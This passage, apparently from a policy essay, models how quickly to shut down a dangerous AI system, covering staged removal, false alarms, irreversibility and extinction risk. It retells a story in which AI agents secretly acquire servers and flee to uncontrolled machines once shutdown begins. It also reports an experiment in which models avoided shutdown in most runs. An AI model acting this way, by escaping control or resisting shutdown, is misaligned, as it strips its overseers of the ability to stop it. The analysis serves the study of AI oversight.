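Let A be 100, τ three months and L 1,000. If the chance of an accident is 1% a month, running the system causes 10 units of harm a month on average. Preparation at first reduces the disruption by 33 units a month, so waiting is worthwhile. After 3.6 months that rate has fallen to 10, and further waiting does more harm than good. Removing the system at that point causes an average of 66 units of harm (30 from disruption and 36 from the risk of an accident during the wait), compared with 100 for stopping at once.

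| Monthly chance of an accident | Best removal period | Cost of removal over that period | Cost of keeping the system for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5 months | 14 | 24 |
| 0.5% | 5.7 months | 43 | 113 |
| 1% | 3.6 months | 66 | 214 |
| 2% | 1.5 months | 91 | 384 |
| 5% | Stop at once | 100 | 708 |

The last column assumes that an accident would end the system's use, so there can be at most one. At 1% a month, the chance of an accident within two years is 21.4%, which gives the expected loss of 214.

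Immediate shutdown becomes the best choice when the chance of an accident reaches 3.3% a month. That threshold is lower when users are better prepared. If tested fallbacks already cut A from 100 to 30, immediate shutdown would be best even at 1% a month.

Slower preparation can be a reason to allow less time, because each month of waiting achieves less. If users needed six months instead of three to remove 63% of the disruption, the best removal period at 1% would fall from 3.6 months to 3.1. If they needed ten months, immediate shutdown would be best. Having no replacement in sight may therefore be a reason to shut the system down sooner, even when users cite it to ask for a long wind-down.

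The model probably underestimates the value of very short notice. One day of preparation removes only about 1 unit of disruption in the model, but in practice a day might be enough for hospitals to print lists of patients' medicines and call in extra staff, which could remove 10 units. Even if the chance of an accident were 5% a month, a day's delay would add only 1.6 units of expected harm. A government that decides on immediate shutdown should therefore give a few hours' or a day's notice, unless it has reason to think an accident is about to happen.

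### Ending the most dangerous use first

In the model so far, none of the danger goes away until the whole system is switched off. But if some uses are much more dangerous than others, shutting the system down one use at a time can do less harm than shutting it all down at once, whether now or later.

Suppose a model drafts documents and answers questions for thousands of organisations, and a few of them also let it change other software without supervision. This unsupervised use accounts for 60% of the danger but only 20% of the disruption from a shutdown. Ending it at once causes 20 units of harm. The remaining uses carry a danger of 4 units a month instead of 10, and ending them without preparation would cause 80 units of disruption. The best period for removing them is 5.7 months, with 35 units of harm. The total harm is about 55 units, compared with 66 for removing everything after 3.6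 months.

Ending the dangerous use quickly also makes it safe to give most users two more months to prepare than they would have if every use had to end at the same time.

An operator can decide which uses to shut down first by dividing each use's share of the danger by its share of the disruption and starting with the highest result. This is a better rule than starting with whatever is easiest to replace or exempting all critical work. An ambulance service's use of a model might deserve an exemption if it adds almost nothing to the danger, but not if attackers could exploit that use to do great damage.

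The advantage of a staged shutdown shrinks as the danger grows. When the danger is 5% a month, the operator should still end the most dangerous use at once and the rest within about 26 days. The total harm is then 97 units, barely less than the 100 from stopping everything immediately.

Removing an AI system one use at a time also requires telling the uses apart. The US government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled two models for everyone in June 2026 because it could not verify its users' nationality at scale, according to Small Wars Journal. Hospitals that design a separate off switch for each AI tool, as Bruce describes, could much more easily stop one and keep the others. But separate switches would not help if the danger came from something all the uses shared, such as a flaw that attackers could exploit through any account.

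### Growing dependence, lasting damage and overruns

Delay does more harm if users are becoming more dependent on the system. Suppose A, the harm from an immediate shutdown, grows continuously at 5% a month, from 100 to about 182 after a year. If the danger is 1% a month, starting the removal after that year does 84 units of harm instead of 66. The year of waiting also adds about 120 units of expected harm from accidents.

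If the operator instead discovers after that year that the danger is 5% a month, removing the system over about 18 days is slightly better than shutting it down immediately. Greater dependence can therefore justify a slower removal. Even so, the total harm is 179 units, compared with 100 if the operator had shut the system down immediately a year earlier, before that dependence developed.

Lasting damage changes the best removal period only if preparation can reduce it. Suppose removing the system does 50 units of permanent harm however slowly it happens, perhaps because no replacement is as good. Waiting does not reduce this harm, so the best removal period stays the same, but the harm may be a reason not to remove the system at all. If the danger is only 0.1% a month, the total harm from removal is 64 units, and keeping the system is better unless people expect to use it for more than five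 years.

Now suppose that the 50 units of lasting damage come from firms that a sudden stop would bankrupt but preparation would save. This raises A to 150. When the danger is 1% a month, the best period rises from 3.6 months to 4.8. Immediate shutdown becomes the best choice only when the danger reaches 5% a month.

Staged removals also tend to take longer than planned. The Pentagon, for example, stopped using Claude more than five weeks after its first deadline. The more dangerous the system, the less a government can rely on an optimistic timetable. In the model, if the risk is 1% a month, a removal planned for 3.6 months would do more harm than an immediate shutdown only if the same preparation took over seven months. If the risk is 2% a month, the planned removal takes 1.5 months, and a two-week overrun would remove its whole advantage over an immediate shutdown.

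When a removal is running late, the operator should consider only the effects of waiting longer. If preparation has stalled, another month prevents no disruption and adds 10 units of expected harm, so the operator should switch the system off even though users aren't ready. If a replacement is due in two weeks and would remove most of the disruption, waiting for it may be right even though the project is already late.

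### When both choices are irreversible

Whether to wait for more evidence about a danger depends partly on which mistakes can be undone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for natural areas. A government can't restore a wilderness after building on it, but it can leave the wilderness alone and still build later, when it knows more about what people value. Preservation therefore has extra value as long as the government expects to learn more. Economists call this the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

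People on both sides of the shutdown debate can argue that their choice is easier to reverse. Those who favour stopping early can say that an operator can restart a model but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Those who favour waiting can reply that the operator can always switch the system off next month, while a shutdown now may close firms and scatter skilled staff.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) analyses a case where both choices are partly irreversible. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But pollution may stay in the air for decades, which is a reason to act now. Pindyck cites a model by Charles Kolstad in which faster learning favours cutting pollution sooner if the cost of the policy is recoverable. If part of the cost is not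 recoverable, faster learning can favour acting either earlier or later.

Waiting for information can make a large difference to the decision. In Pindyck's basic model, if the interest rate is 4% and the harm from each unit of pollution fluctuates by 20% a year with no trend, the government should wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour action. The economist Charles Sims writes that irreversible policy costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. He re-examines this result for cases where damage becomes irreversible at a tipping point that the government can still avoid.

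These results are a poor guide to an AI system that could cause a sudden catastrophe. In Pindyck's basic model, pollution accumulates gradually, and a government that waits a year can still act on what it learns. With a dangerous AI system, people may not learn that the danger is real until the accident happens. The environmental research does support the more modest conclusion that "stop now, because catastrophes are irreversible" and "wait, because shutdowns are irreversible" are both incomplete arguments. The choice also depends on how likely stopping or waiting is to be a mistake, how much harm each mistake would do, and how soon better evidence will arrive.

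### How to deal with a possible false alarm

Suppose there is a 30% chance that an alarm about the system is right and the system has a 5% monthly chance of an accident, and a 70% chance that the alarm is false and the system is safe. The average chance of an accident is then 1.5% a month. If nobody can find out more, it is best to remove the system over 2.4 months, with an expected harm of 81 units. Immediate shutdown would be best if the alarm were more than two-thirds likely to be right.

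Investigating can be much better than either of these plans. Suppose experts can find out within two weeks whether the danger is real, and that a two-week pause would do 15 units of harm. The operator could pause the system during the investigation and restart it if the alarm was false, or leave it running and switch it off only if the experts confirmed the danger. Ignoring any preparation that users make during those two weeks, the costs are:

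| Policy | If the danger is real | If the alarm is false | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then decide | 100 | 15 | 40.5 |
| Keep running, then decide | 125 | 0 | 37.5 |

Keeping the system running is slightly better here. Pausing becomes better once the alarm is more than 37.5% likely to be right, compared with the two-thirds needed to justify a permanent shutdown. An operator can therefore reasonably pause a system on evidence too weak to justify shutting it down permanently.

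Pausing a system works only if the investigation is quick, because a three-month pause could do almost as much damage as a permanent shutdown. So operators who want to pause a system safely need to have investigators and tests ready before an alarm is raised.

Whether to pause first also depends on how accurate the alarms are. Imagine that a regulator monitors 1,000 AI systems like the one in the example, of which 20 are dangerous. Its monitoring raises an alarm for 18 of the dangerous systems and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only 16% of the alarms are right. Pausing after every alarm would cause 1,470 units of needless harm by interrupting safe systems, while leaving the systems running during the investigations would add only 450 units of expected harm from the dangerous ones. If better monitoring cut the false alarms from 98 to 10, 64% of alarms would be right. The needless harm would fall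 to 150 units, and pausing first would be the better policy.

### Those who would stop early and those who fear false alarms

People who favour stopping early expect decision-makers to wait too long. In the Second Thoughts essay, Steve Newman gives the example of Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when the mayor of New Orleans resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm reached the city. More than 70,000 people were unable to leave, and hundreds died. Newman wants clear criteria for a shutdown and a truly independent group, probably a government body, with the authority to order one. He compares the group's role to that of the safety officer who decides when to destroy a failed rocket. He admits the criteria will be difficult to write.

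Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated limits or a precautionary shutdown can act on warning signals alone, before anyone fully understands the problem. This is a good argument when a system can do great damage within minutes. But the system also needs a safe way to stop. If an AI system is directing aircraft, cutting it off without handing control to someone else could cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent.

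Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry more that officials will order shutdowns too readily. CyberScoop's opinion article argues that the bill gives the government too much discretion over what counts as a danger, and that a company's revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous its AI agents are. A shutdown on weak evidence would be especially harmful if the same model supported banks, power grids and water systems. Repeated false alarms could also lead users to ignore warnings or find ways around the switch.

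A record of false alarms can be misleading, though, because a shutdown that prevents an accident may look unnecessary afterwards. Investigators can reduce this problem by testing the system for the danger after it is off, when doing so is safer.

Both camps have reason to want options between a full shutdown and doing nothing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for such options after the June order took two models offline worldwide for 18 days. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch should be a set of actions that can stop, isolate or "safely degrade" a system. He thinks companies must decide in advance how they will respond. For example, an operator could remove a model's access to other software on weak evidence and switch it off only on strong evidence. This would reduce the harm from false alarms while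 still stopping the most dangerous use.

### What if nobody knows how dangerous the system is?

The best removal period depends heavily on h, the monthly chance of an accident, and experts may disagree about h by a factor of 50 or more. Suppose one expert estimates 0.1% and another 5%. The first would allow 10.5 months for removal, and the second would shut the system down immediately. If both estimates seem equally likely to be right, the average is 2.55% and the best period is about 24 days. This is much closer to the second expert's answer because the higher estimate adds far more to the average.

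Shutting down too quickly or too slowly is much worse than following the best plan. Stopping at once when the true chance is 0.1% is 86 units worse, and taking 3.6 months when it is 5% is 111 units worse. These differences are a reason to fund better estimates, and not to treat either immediate shutdown or slow removal as the safe default.

Estimates for extreme dangers are especially uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which humans have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during 18 months of rapid development. If the danger were constant, this would be about 7% a month. But the figure is a judgement about future systems, so it can't be used as an estimate of h for a system in use today.

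Gan also separates the danger of running a model from the danger of developing a stronger one. Pausing development removes only the second danger, so it would not make a dangerous system already in use safe. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which half of US adults said that AI development should pause, but those people may not want to lose the AI systems they already use.

### Can anyone put a price on extinction?

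The model treats an accident as a loss of L units, which is hard to accept if the accident could kill everyone. Suppose an immediate shutdown would kill 100,000 people, three months of preparation would prevent 63% of those deaths, and the possible accident would kill all 8 billion people on Earth. Counting only those lives, immediate shutdown does less harm if the monthly chance of extinction is above about one in 240,000. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born would lower that threshold. Nobody can tell whether the chance for a real system is one in 240,000 or one in 24 million, so the calculation can't settle the question.

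One option is to limit the risk without putting a value on what would be lost. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that no leading AI company should be allowed to create more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. But 1% a month adds up to 21% over two years, so it would be safer to limit the total risk while the system is being removed. If a government accepted a total risk of no more than 2% and the danger was 1% a month, it would have to finish removing the system within two months.

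However, a government that sets such a limit is still judging how much harm the accident would do, only less openly. In the main example, choosing two months instead of 3.6 makes sense only if the accident would do about 1,700 units of harm instead of 1,000. A limit may still be useful because officials can agree on it before a crisis, when nobody knows which company or users will suffer from it.

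The size of the loss also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now and finds that developing AI far more capable than humans is often worth even a high chance of catastrophe. He compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

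Bostrom's argument is about whether and when to create superintelligence, so it gives little reason to keep running an ordinary AI system that society already depends on once it has become dangerous. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan includes a brief pause before full deployment. A pause then would also do users the least harm, because they have not yet built their work around the system.

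### When a wind-down makes the danger worse

Announcing a shutdown can increase the danger. Attackers who have access to a model may use it sooner if they know they will lose it in three months, and employees who oppose the decision may copy its weights. If an announcement doubled the danger from 1% to 2% a month, the best removal period would fall from 3.6 months to 1.5, and staging the removal would save 9 units instead of 34. If it raised the danger above 3.3% a month, the system should be switched off at once, even though the original 1% did not justify doing so.

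A delay could also give the AI system time to react. In a story in Newman's essay, AI agents secretly acquire servers to run more copies of themselves. The company's board asks for 24 hours to investigate before it shuts down a product that thousands of businesses rely on. The agents detect that engineers have shut down some of their servers, and they move to others that the company doesn't control.

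There is limited evidence that current systems would resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which three older models avoided a shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while solving maths problems. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour, and eliminated it in a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers. He concludes that such results don't show that an AI system would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. For most removals, attackers and people with money at stake are probably a more immediate reason to expect the danger to rise.

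Keeping a shutdown secret also prevents users from preparing for it. Regular drills partly solve this problem, because they prepare users without revealing that a real shutdown is coming.

### Who suffers from a shutdown, and who is protected?

Adding up everyone's losses hides who bears them. Suppose a system's users would suffer all of the disruption from a shutdown but only 10% of the harm from an accident. If the chance of an accident is 1% a month, they would want to take 10.5 months to remove the system. Society's total loss would then be 108 units, compared with 100 for immediate shutdown. Outsiders would want immediate shutdown because they suffer none of the disruption. Neither group would choose 3.6 months, which minimizes the total loss.

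Fines could make companies give more weight to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, or about $600 million a month. If each unit in the model is worth $1 billion, a system with a 1% monthly chance of an accident imposes an expected loss of $10 billion a month. The fine would be far smaller than that loss, but it might still exceed the profit from running the system.

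Compensation could make a faster removal acceptable to users. Shortening it from 10.5 months to 3.6 would leave users 20 units worse off and outsiders 62 units better off. Any payment from outsiders to users between those amounts would leave both groups better off on average. But money can't compensate a patient who dies because a hospital lost its AI system. Where lives depend on the system, the government should spend the money on extra staff and working fallbacks before the shutdown, rather than on payments afterwards.
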